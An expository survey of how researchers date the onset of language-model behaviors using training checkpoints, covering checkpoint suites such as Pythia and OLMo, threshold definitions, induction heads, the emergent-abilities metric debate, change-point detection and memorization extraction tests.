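# Dating when a language model acquired a behavior, using saved training checkpoints

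## Checkpoints, training time and what counts as the onset of a behavior

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A training checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point during training. Most developers publish only the finished model, but a few have published series of checkpoints, some of which include the untrained network. Since 2021, researchers have used these series to work out when a model began to recite a passage of its training text, when it could first solve a given kind of problem and, more recently, when it developed harmful tendencies. An auditor who knows when a behavior began can investigate what the model was training on at that point.

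Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the network in batches. For each batch, an algorithm measures how badly the network predicted each next token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each update is a training step. Much of this literature relies on the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced them, describes batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one step uses 2,097,152 tokens. Training ran for 143,000 steps, or just under 300 billion tokens.

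Many developers add shorter training stages after pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the OLMo models, adds midtraining and an extension to longer documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes these stages as differing in their data and in their learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers (often by a method called DPO), and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model receives rewards for its outputs.

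### What a checkpoint has to contain

The weights are enough to run and test a model, but resuming training exactly also requires the optimizer state, the position in the data and the position in the learning-rate schedule. The optimizer is the algorithm that turns prediction errors into weight updates, and Pythia's developers used a common one called Adam. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients (how the error would change if that weight changed) and another of their squares, and both affect the size of the next update. Restarting from the weights alone resets these averages, so the run drifts away from the original. Since Adam stores two extra numbers for every weight, a full save takes roughly three times the space of the weights if everything is kept at the same precision.

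An experiment in *Pythia* shows why it is useful to save the optimizer state along with the weights. The team resumed training from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of the run, and repeated the last 7% of training on the same data, except that feminine pronouns replaced the masculine ones. They did this at four model sizes, and for one size they also went back 63 billion tokens. The retrained models were less biased on a targeted benchmark. With the weights alone, the team could have measured the bias at each checkpoint, but they could not have replayed the end of training with only the pronouns changed, which is how they linked the bias to the pronouns. A full save also helps a developer date a behavior that appeared between two checkpoints, because they can resume from the earlier one and save more often on the way to the later one.

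### Reading a date off two checkpoints

Suppose a model fails the test for a behavior at checkpoint A and passes it at the next checkpoint, B. The onset of the behavior, the first point in training at which the model passes the test, lies after A and no later than B. This range is the onset interval. Without further training runs, studying the two checkpoints cannot show where in the interval the onset occurred.

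The width of the interval depends on the saving schedule. The model page for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* lists 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step uses 2.1 million tokens, so a behavior absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000 began after the model had trained on between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. From step 1,000 on, checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. That interval doubles the total training between steps 1,000 and 2,000 but adds only 0.7% between steps 142,000 and 143,000. The schedule therefore dates early behaviors only to within a factor of two, and late ones much more precisely relative to the training already done.

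Published work often gives one number instead of an interval, usually the interval's later end. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, define a breakthrough as the first checkpoint at which a measure exceeds a threshold, and Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, define emergence time the same way. Such a date can be late by up to the full gap between that checkpoint and the previous one.

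The precision of an onset date depends on the spacing of the checkpoints that were tested, which can be wider than the spacing of those saved. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) had checkpoints a thousand steps apart in *PolyPythias*, but to save computing they evaluated downstream tasks only every ten thousand steps from step 3,000 on, which widened the interval from 2.1 to 21 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model over at most the first trillion tokens, roughly one every 20 billion, and judged that fine enough to put simple skills in order. It may well be, but at that spacing two skills that begin 15 billion tokens apart can get the same date.

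Dating an onset also requires an early checkpoint that does not yet show the behavior. Aoyama and Wilcox studied why language models' word predictions match human reading times best early in training and less well later. They suspected a brief early period in which specialized attention heads form. (An attention head is a component that looks back at earlier tokens; one well-studied kind, the induction head, continues a pattern seen earlier in the same text.) In the Pythia models this period falls around 2 billion tokens. They also considered BLOOM, a family of five models released in 2022, but left it out because its available checkpoints probably all came after the change. The onset interval for BLOOM would have run from the untrained network to the first saved checkpoint, which is too wide to be of much use. Instead, they trained small GPT-2 models and saved checkpoints at 500,000 tokens,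 1 million, 2 million and so on up to 256 million, and then every half billion up to 10 billion. Each run took about 70 hours on a single graphics processor.

Newer suites can also lack early checkpoints. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how models come to prefer correct word forms ("I love books" over "I love book"). In Pythia, the preference began to change before about 100 million tokens. They could not date the change in OLMo 3 because the first checkpoint Ai2 released after step 0 is from step 1,000, by which time the model had read about 4.2 billion tokens.

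### What counts as passing

Everything so far takes the test for granted. Most studies score the model on a task and require the score to clear a bar, and there are two common ways to set it. An absolute threshold is a fixed score, such as 80% accuracy. Writing f(c) for the score at checkpoint c and θ for the threshold, the reported onset is

t = min { c : f(c) > θ }.

A relative threshold is a fixed fraction α of the best score that the same model reaches on the task:

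t = min { c : f(c) ≥ α · max f }.

The two can give very different dates for the same scores. *How2Everything* (2026) evaluates checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, Ai2's model with about one billion weights, on How2Bench, a benchmark of how-to procedures. The token counts below are converted from training steps at 2.1 million tokens a step.

| Pretraining step | Tokens seen | Score on How2Bench |
|---|---|---|
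| 20,000 | 42 billion | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 210 billion | 0.56 |
| 190,000 | 400 billion | 0.76 |
| 380,000 | 800 billion | 0.80 |
| 760,000 | 1.6 trillion | 0.96 |
| 1,140,000 | 2.4 trillion | 1.51 |
| 1,530,000 | 3.2 trillion | 1.49 |
| 1,907,359 | 4.0 trillion | 1.59 |
| After midtraining | | 6.39 |

With an absolute threshold of 1.0, the onset interval runs from step 760,000 to step 1,140,000. With a relative threshold of one half, the model needs a score of 0.795, half its best score of 1.59, and it barely exceeds that at step 380,000. But the best score depends on where the run ends. If midtraining counts as part of the run, the best score is 6.39, half of it is about 3.2, and every pretraining checkpoint scores well below that. The onset then moves from the first fifth of pretraining to some point after pretraining ended, though the earlier measurements are unchanged. A relative date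 can shift whenever a developer trains a model further, and nobody can compute it with confidence until the run ends.

Absolute thresholds have a different drawback: a weak model may never reach them. The 7B version of OLMo 2 passes a score of 5 between steps 93,000 and 187,000, but the 1B version never passes it during pretraining. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that never passed into one group at the end of the order. They tested nine models on 91 simple and composite tasks, and found that skills appeared in a similar order across models with absolute thresholds but not with relative ones. That is some reason to prefer absolute thresholds when comparing models. I think they also suit auditors better, because an auditor normally wants to know whether a model did something harmful at a given rate, and seldom whether it had reached half of its eventual rate.

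The formulas above pick out a first passage, meaning the first time the model crosses the threshold, even if it later falls back below. In the table, with the threshold at 1.5, the 1B model passes at step 1,140,000, drops to 1.49 at step 1,530,000 and passes again at the end. A dip of 0.02 may be noise, but real declines happen too. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tasks fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size they trained except the largest, and fell most in the smallest models. An auditor who needs to know whether a behavior persisted after its first passage therefore has to test the later checkpoints as well.

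Some researchers date onset to the point where a score accelerates most, rather than where it crosses a threshold. Aoyama and Wilcox considered this definition but chose a threshold because it is less sensitive to small fluctuations. The onset also depends on which score is used, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether sudden jumps come from the model or the metric.

The date of onset can also depend on whether a test uses the model's answers or its internal state. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia-1B at step 1,000 the words "The keys to the cabinet". The model's own output layer scored "is" above "are". When they passed the same internal state through the output layer of the finished model, "are" scored higher. A date based on the model's answers would put the skill after step 1,000, while a date based on its internal state could put it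 earlier. Both dates are valid, but they mark the onset of different things, so a date means little unless the test is reported with it.

### The public checkpoint suites

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) calls the scarcity of intermediate checkpoints a major challenge for the study of pretraining. Existing suites vary widely in how often they save checkpoints during a run. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) released Parc, one of the densest suites, which covers three network architectures. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the checkpoint spacing for OLMo 3 and Apertus, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes an extra series of checkpoints that Ai2 released for the early training of OLMo 2 1B. In the table, a blank cell means that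 the papers named in its row give no figure, and averages are calculated by simple division.

| Suite and model sizes | Checkpoints per run | Spacing in steps | Spacing in tokens | Data order public? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 runs from Stanford (2021): 124M and 355M, five seeds each | 600 | 10 at the start, about 670 on average | 5 million at the start, about 350 million on average | Corpus public | van der Wal and colleagues; Michaelov and colleagues |
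| MultiBERTs (2022): 25 runs of one size | 28, for 5 of the runs | | | | van der Wal and colleagues |
| BLOOM (2022): 560M to 176B | 8 | | | Corpus not public when work on Pythia began | *Pythia* |
| Pythia (2023): 70M to 12B | 154 | Doubling to 512, then 1,000 | Doubling to 1.07 billion, then 2.1 billion | Yes | EleutherAI |
| LLM360 Amber: 7B | 360 | | | | He and colleagues |
| OLMo (2024): 7B | | Sparser than OLMo 2 before step 1,000 | | | He and colleagues |
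| OLMo 2: 7B | | 150, 600, 700, 850, 900, then multiples of 1,000 | About 4 billion per 1,000 steps | | He and colleagues |
| OLMo 2: 1B, early-training series | 37 | 1,000, up to step 36,000 | 2.1 billion | | *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* |
| PolyPythias (2025): 14M to 410M, ten seeds each | 154 | As Pythia | As Pythia | Yes, for each seed | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Parc (2025): 130M to 169M, 18 runs | 73 | About 55 on average | About 29 million on average | Corpus public | Michaelov and colleagues |
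| OLMo 3 (2025): 7B, first stage | About 1,400 | 1,000 | 4.2 billion | | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
| Apertus: 8B | About 70 | | 210 billion | | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
| Small controlled runs (2026): 31M, four runs | At least 16 | | 10 billion in the whole run | Yes, Pythia's | He and colleagues |

Few checkpoint suites combine dense early coverage with long training. A Parc run lasts only 4,000 steps and ends at 2.1 billion tokens. Parc has 73 checkpoints in that span, and Pythia has 12. Apertus trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but its first checkpoint interval covers 210 billion, two thirds of Pythia's entire run. He et al. needed several checkpoints around step 1,000 and rejected most other suites because they lacked them. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps, or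 about 94 billion tokens, apart.

### Steps, tokens and the order of the data

Training steps are a poor unit for comparing dates across suites because the number of tokens per step varies. Step 1,000 falls at about 0.5 billion tokens in the Stanford GPT-2 runs, 2.1 billion in Pythia and 4.2 billion in OLMo 3. Tokens per step can also change within a single model's training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) lists step 8,000 of OLMo 3's first stage at 34 billion tokens, or 4.2 million per step. In the second stage, the step counter restarts from zero, and 2,000 steps add 4.2 billion tokens, half the earlier rate.

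Converting training steps to tokens is error-prone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* equates about 1.4 million steps of OLMo 3 with roughly 10 trillion tokens, whereas *Probe with Participation Trophies* gives 5.93 trillion for the end of the first stage, at step 1,413,814. Only the second figure fits the rate of 4.2 million tokens a step. Pythia exists in two versions, so studies need to specify which one they used. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to make training settings such as batch size consistent, and only the second release includes checkpoints from before step 1,000.

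Tokens are the better measure of training time for most purposes, but Aoyama and Wilcox varied the batch size of their GPT-2 models and found that the timing of the early transition also depended on the number of updates. Their small models went through it at around 64 million tokens, compared with 2 billion for Pythia. It seems safest to report both tokens and updates.

Some questions require knowing which text the model was trained on at each step, not just the token count. EleutherAI published a tool that rebuilds the exact batches, so anyone can look up the contents of a given Pythia step. This is more complicated for the models trained on the deduplicated corpus, which has only 207 billion tokens. They began a second pass at around step 98,700, so they were trained on part of the text twice. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints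 may not match the published data order.

Individual checkpoints can be faulty too. Michaelov et al. dropped one of the five larger GPT-2 runs because of a known problem, and in another run they found a single outlying checkpoint, at step 256,000. He et al. found an anomaly in Pythia-1B at step 116,000. One bad checkpoint can look like the sudden loss or onset of a behavior, so a date based on a single checkpoint needs to be checked against neighboring checkpoints.

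## 2021–2023: sudden jumps in training and the argument that the metric creates them

In early work on dating skills, researchers often had to train the model themselves. For *Probing Across Time* (2021), Liu, Wang and colleagues reproduced the pretraining of RoBERTa, a 125-million-weight model that learns by filling in hidden words. They ran it for a million steps and kept about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps plus a denser group in the first 12,800. They tested each checkpoint for grammar, factual knowledge, common sense and reasoning, and dated each kind of knowledge using relative thresholds of 90%, 95% and 97%.

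The model learned grammar early. On grammar tests that trained a small classifier to predict grammatical labels from the model's internal state, the model made 97% of its total improvement in the first fifth of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, it took more than half the run to reach 97% of the best score, and on many reasoning tests it showed no learning.

The team also ran into problems that recur in later work. In one reasoning test, the model chooses between words like "always" and "never" to complete a sentence about whether chickens have horns. The model scored best at step 0, before any training, so a relative threshold would date the skill to the untrained network even though the model never learned it. In the grammar tests, a more powerful classifier scored well even on random weights, presumably because the classifier itself was learning the task, so the team kept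 to a linear one. Their results also disagreed with those of Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), who had followed a similar model, ALBERT, and found that linguistic and factual knowledge did not generally improve as training went on. Liu, Wang and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the choice of tests, since Chiang's team had measured factual knowledge with a test on which scores level off quickly.

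### How an induction head works

Some of RoBERTa's scores rose quickly and leveled off, while others crept upward or fluctuated, but none of them showed what had changed inside the network. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported an abrupt change that they could connect to a particular mechanism. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic, where they could save checkpoints of their own models as often as they liked.

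Suppose a story mentions "Privet Drive" near the beginning, and the model has just read "Privet" for the second time. Treating each word as one token, an induction head continues the pattern like this:

1. A head in an earlier layer, which researchers call a previous-token head, writes into each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Drive" now holds a record of "Privet".
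2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Privet", with the records at all earlier positions. The best match is at "Drive", so the head gives that position most of its attention.
3. The head copies the token it attends to, which raises the probability that the model will predict "Drive" next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. A standard network needs at least two layers to implement it. A single head computes its attention from the two tokens it compares, and the word "Drive" alone contains no information about what came before it, so a head in an earlier layer has to add that information first.

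To score a head, researchers feed the model a sequence of n random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. Random tokens keep the model from relying on phrases it has memorized. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that the head gives, throughout the second copy, to the token that followed the current token the first time:

score = (1/n) · Σ α(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n,

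where α(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. With n = 50, a head at position 70 should attend to position 21, because position 20 holds the same token as position 70 and position 21 holds the one that followed. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues also required that the head's output raise the predicted score of the token it attends to.

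### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text, by comparing the loss (the prediction error, measured in nats) at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The gap was less than 0.15 nats early in training, grew to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed while the gap was growing.

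The loss curve also changed at that point. Loss normally falls steeply at first and then flattens steadily, but in models with more than one layer the curve briefly grew steeper again, the only time in training that it did so. The loss averages over many thousands of predictions, and a skill such as arithmetic affects too few of them to make a visible bump in the curve. A visible bump therefore implies that a large share of the model's predictions changed. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

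The shared timing could be a coincidence, or both changes could have a common cause, so the team tested for a causal link. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and little in-context learning. The team then altered the architecture so that a head could blend the information at each position with information from the position before, which makes one layer enough for an induction head. With this change, the one-layer model went through the transition, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than the unmodified version. When the team switched off the induction heads in small models without MLP layers (the other main type of layer), almost all the in-context learning disappeared. These experiments are strong evidence of a causal link in small models. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and the team acknowledged that models might learn at this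 point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

The evidence on timing is also weaker for large models. The small models trained for 10,000 steps, about 10 billion tokens, and the team saved a snapshot every 50 steps. Their transition fell between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, so around 40 snapshots cover it. For models of up to 13 billion weights, the team had only 14 or 15 snapshots, each at twice the step count of the last. One falls at 2.15 billion tokens and, for the four smallest of these models, the next falls at 4.3 billion. Two such points can't show whether a score jumped or climbed steadily between them. The team cited this low time resolution as a reason for caution.

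Changes in training settings can also bend a loss curve. When the team reduced weight decay (a pull on the weights toward zero) at about 5 billion tokens, every small model's loss curve shifted slightly. The learning rate was also still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps the small models' transition. The one-layer models had the same learning-rate schedule and no bump, so the schedule cannot be the whole explanation. Still, a researcher who finds a kink in a loss curve should check whether a setting changed at that point before calling it the onset of a skill.

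*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes a second case, in which BERT-style masked language models learned grammar. Certain attention heads came to follow particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. These heads specialized within a brief window that coincided with a steep drop in the loss, and the models' grammatical abilities developed afterward. When the researchers suppressed the specialization during training, those abilities did not develop properly.

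### The argument that the metric creates the jump

Meanwhile, researchers were debating sudden jumps between smaller and larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarizes their argument that an all-or-nothing score can jump even when the chance of a correct step rises smoothly, and their finding that most curves became smooth when they replotted the results with continuous scores. Schaeffer's team accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

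Suppose an answer has 10 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match counts the answer as correct only if every token is right, which happens with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token (p) | Exact match on 10 tokens (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 93.3% | 50% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

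If p rises by one percentage point for every billion tokens of training, it passes 50% at 50 billion tokens, but exact match does not reach 50% until about 93 billion. Exact match takes 79 billion tokens to reach 10% and only 14 billion more to reach 50%. A researcher with checkpoints at 60, 80 and 100 billion tokens would record exact-match scores of 0.6%, 10.7% and 100%, which look like a sudden jump even though accuracy per token rises in a straight line. Longer answers delay the date further. On a 50-token answer, p has to reach 98.6% before exact match passes 50%. Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in the same answers, exact match is higher than p¹⁰ and the delay is shorter.

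How much the choice of metric affects the date depends on how the researcher defines onset. With an absolute threshold, the metric changes only how the threshold is expressed. Requiring exact match above 50% selects the same checkpoint as requiring p above 93.3%. With a relative threshold, the metric changes the date. If the run ends at p = 95%, the model reaches half of its best per-token score, 47.5%, at 47.5 billion tokens. It reaches half of its best exact-match score about 41 billion tokens later, at p = 88.6%. A definition based on the steepest rise is even more sensitive to the metric, because in this example per-token accuracy has no steepest point and exact match rises most steeply at the very end.

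An all-or-nothing score can still be the right one. If the concern is that a model will reproduce a ten-character access code, the date that matters is when exact match passes some rate, because a code with only nine correct characters doesn't work. Per-token accuracy would show that the model was approaching that point.

### From model size to training time

The multiplication works the same way whether p rises with model size or with training, so the same objection applies to a jump in exact match across checkpoints. But jumps across training are easier to investigate. A researcher has to train a new model to find out what happens between two model sizes, and that model will differ from its neighbors in its random starting weights as well as its size. Within a single training run, a developer can save as many intermediate checkpoints as storage allows.

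The objection has less force against the induction-head results. Loss is a continuous score of the kind Schaeffer's team recommended, and its curve still bent. The prefix-matching score is an average of shares of attention, with no pass mark. It isn't linear, because a network turns raw match scores into attention through an exponential function. Suppose one position competes with 99 others that all have equal scores, and its advantage grows at a steady rate. Its share of attention stays below 10% until the advantage reaches 2.4, passes 50% at 4.6 and reaches 90% at 6.8. So steady growth can produce a fairly sudden switch here too. But the exponential is part of the network's own computation and later layers receive its result, so a sudden switch in attention is a sudden change in how the model processes the text. Exact match, by contrast, is a calculation that an evaluator applies afterward.

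Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared all-or-nothing and continuous measures in a single run. They trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights and tracked four scores on repeated random sequences: prefix matching, an attention head's direct contribution to the right prediction, the model's accuracy at predicting the repeated token, and the average rank of that token among all 50,257 in the vocabulary. All four, including the continuous measures, changed abruptly at around the same time. Accuracy, the all-or-nothing measure, rose slightly later than the others, as the metric argument predicts, because it doesn't change when the right token moves from last place to second. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps while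 others persist, including reorganizations inside the network.

### Breakthroughs that an average loss hides

An average can hide a jump, just as an all-or-nothing score can exaggerate one. Suppose a skill affects one prediction in 10,000, and learning it suddenly cuts the loss on those predictions by 2 nats. The average loss falls by 0.0002 nats, too little to notice. If a model learns a thousand such skills at moments spread evenly over the run, the average falls in an almost straight line even though the model learned each one suddenly.

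Olsson and colleagues had already broken down an average loss in this way, by tracking individual tokens in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. During the transition, the model became much better at predicting the last part of "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted it again. The average loss combines these opposite changes, while the separate curves show that the model had started predicting repeats of earlier text.

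Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that abrupt changes happen throughout training and that averaging the loss across examples hides most of them. They break down each example's change in loss along the main directions in which the weights move, then group examples whose losses change similarly. A drop that is not visible in the total loss can then appear in one group's curve. They tested this on arithmetic and natural language and found groups that corresponded to recognizable skills. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that no behavior began during that part of training. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which behavior to test for could use the groups to find candidates.

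Hong and Hong also report a transition that the loss curve did not show. They trained a 3.6-million-weight model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, counted the correct and incorrect words in its output, and found a point where several word statistics shifted together. They think the metric argument doesn't apply to these measures because the measures have no task cutoffs. But a five-letter word is correct only if all five characters are, so counting correct words is an exact-match score. The shift could be real, but results from a single small model scored this way don't rule out the possibility that the model improved smoothly.

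### Predicting the date of a transition

If a transition comes from the model and its training conditions, researchers should be able to predict its date. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with different batch sizes (B, the number of sequences per step) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens per sequence). They dated each transition by fitting connected straight lines to the prefix-matching curve and taking the first bend, which marks the start of the rise. The number of steps before induction heads began to form followed a simple formula:

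steps = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62), where T = e^13.26, or about 574,000.

A model has seen steps × B × C tokens, so the date in tokens is roughly T · B^0.63 · C^0.38. Predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batch of 1,024 and context of 2,048, it gives about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. The same circuit therefore starts to form after 18 times as many tokens in Pythia, but a seventh as many steps. Step 390 falls between Pythia's checkpoints at 256 and 512, and researchers can see the start only because the early checkpoints follow a doubling schedule. Aoyama and Wilcox gave a later date for Pythia, around 2 billion tokens, perhaps partly because they waited for a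 score to cross a threshold.

Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it. Induction heads did not form if either value was too low, and reliability had more than twice the effect of frequency. A model may therefore never acquire a behavior, however long it trains, if the relevant pattern is too rare or too unreliable in its training data.

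The effect of context length on when induction heads emerge depends on the task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal artificial task with a simplified network. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head. In this setting, the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length. In the GPT-2 runs on natural text, however, induction heads emerged in fewer steps when the context was longer. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another artificial task. A longer context makes it harder to find the right earlier token, but in natural text it also provides more tokens per step and more repeated pairs to learn from, and these advantages seem to outweigh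 the difficulty.

### Change-point detection

Change-point detection can date a transition without a pass mark. An algorithm searches the whole series of scores for the checkpoint where they shift most. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied it to grammar. They trained a model of the OPT design on 100 million words and tested it on 67 types of sentence pair, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. At each checkpoint they measured how much more probability the model assigned to one sentence than to the other. In 24 of the 67 types, the model assigned higher probability to the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training.

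They dated the shifts with two methods. The first, which they call CUSUM, compares the average gap before each checkpoint t with the average gap after it, and picks the t with the largest difference. The second, from the ruptures software library, divides the series so that each segment is as uniform as possible. The two dates often differ widely. For one type of agreement between determiners and nouns, CUSUM gives step 20,000 and ruptures gives step 6,850, in a run of 30,800 steps. For gender agreement between a pronoun and its noun, CUSUM gives the earlier date, step 2,300, and ruptures gives step 9,750. Across the nine types that the model got right only later in training, the CUSUM dates average step 20,367 and the ruptures dates average step 6,994.

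Part of the disagreement probably comes from the CUSUM formula. If the gap grows by the same amount at every checkpoint, the difference between the average after t and the average before t is the same for every t, so the date depends on random noise. If the gap grows quickly and then slows down, the difference is largest at the earliest checkpoint allowed, and if the growth speeds up, it is largest at the last. Many of the CUSUM dates fall near one end of the run, at step 350 or at 28,000 and beyond. The formula finds the right checkpoint when the series contains one clean jump, but it returns a date even if there was no jump. The checkpoints were also closer together early in training, and both averages weight every checkpoint equally regardless of spacing.

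Other researchers want to detect a transition before the score rises. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, studied grokking, in which a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly gets them right. They trained small models on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and dated the onset to the first step where accuracy on new examples passed 99%. Throughout training, they recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the correct answers on 100 fixed examples. They fitted a simple linear rule to how these probabilities changed over a short window, and their method raised an alarm when the rule's error exceeded ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows.

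On new runs, the alarm caught four of the five models that grokked. The alarms that came before onset did so by a median of 1,068 steps. The alarm also went off in six of the twelve runs that never grokked. On another set of random seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and missed every transition. Wang and colleagues present the signal as a way to pick out stretches of training for closer study, which seems right given this error rate. They also considered a rival method that tracks which input features the model is sensitive to, but they had saved too few checkpoints to compare the methods fairly.

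## 2023–2026: dating memorization when the order of the data is known

Memorized text is easier to date than induction heads. No single piece of text teaches a model to form induction heads, so researchers infer from scores when the heads formed. Each copy of a memorized passage, however, enters training at a definite step, and because Pythia's data order is public, a researcher can look up that step. If a copy appears at step 40,300, the model cannot have memorized it any earlier. This lower limit is exact however far apart the checkpoints are.

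The upper limit still depends on the checkpoints. EleutherAI's first checkpoint after step 40,300 is from step 41,000, so if the model reproduces the passage there, the onset interval is 700 steps wide. Dating is also harder because many passages occur in the training data more than once, and because a model can sometimes predict a passage well without having trained on it.

### Extraction from a prompt

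The usual test for memorization is whether a model will reproduce a passage word for word. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) adapts a definition from Carlini and colleagues, in which a string is k-extractible if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it when given the k tokens that come before it. For example, if the training data contains "Their email address is me@alice.com" and the model completes "Their email address" with "is me@alice.com", that completion is 3-extractible, counting each word as a token.

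Biderman and colleagues set k at 32 and checked the next 32 tokens. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token it rates most probable. The memorization score is the share of those 32 tokens that match the training text:

score = (1/32) · Σ 1[Gᵢ = Sᵢ], for i from 33 to 64,

where G is the model's output, S is the training text, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A sequence counts as memorized only if its score is 1.

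Even when the data order is known, this test takes a lot of compute. Running text through a model takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so testing the whole corpus at seven checkpoints would take more than twice as much as the original training run. The team therefore tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, and only seven of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, roughly 20,000 steps apart. The data order shows the exact step at which the model saw each sequence, but these tests date the onset of memorization only to within about a seventh of the run.

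*Pythia* uses the same kind of test to examine whether a sequence's position in training affects its chance of being memorized. The developers expected that it would, because they thought a model gradually works new information into what it already represents, which would leave text from late in training in a rawer form. They counted the memorized sequences in successive groups of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. The fit was very good. They concluded that memorized sequences are spread evenly over the run and that a developer cannot prevent memorization by moving sensitive text to the beginning or the end.

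They still advised putting such text at the beginning of the run, because a developer could then see early whether the model was memorizing it.

### What early checkpoints predict

This advice works only if early checkpoints reliably predict what the finished model memorizes, which Biderman and colleagues tested. They compared seven checkpoints on the first 23 million sequences of the data, which all seven had trained on. Precision is the share of the sequences memorized by a checkpoint that the final model also memorizes. Recall is the share of the sequences memorized by the final model that the checkpoint had already memorized.

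| Sequences seen | Share of the run | Precision, 6.9B | Recall, 6.9B | Precision, 12B | Recall, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 16% | 0.919 | 0.513 | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 44 million | 30% | 0.913 | 0.587 | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 65 million | 45% | 0.910 | 0.658 | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 85 million | 58% | 0.910 | 0.721 | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 105 million | 72% | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 126 million | 86% | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

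Low recall matters more than low precision to a developer who wants to stop a run before the model memorizes private data. A false alarm wastes a partly trained model, but a miss means paying for a full run that produces a model that leaks. For the 12B model, predictions made at 16% of the run missed half of the cases of memorization in the finished model, and predictions made at 86% still missed 8%. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code, and the team rewrote its conclusions after fixing the error.

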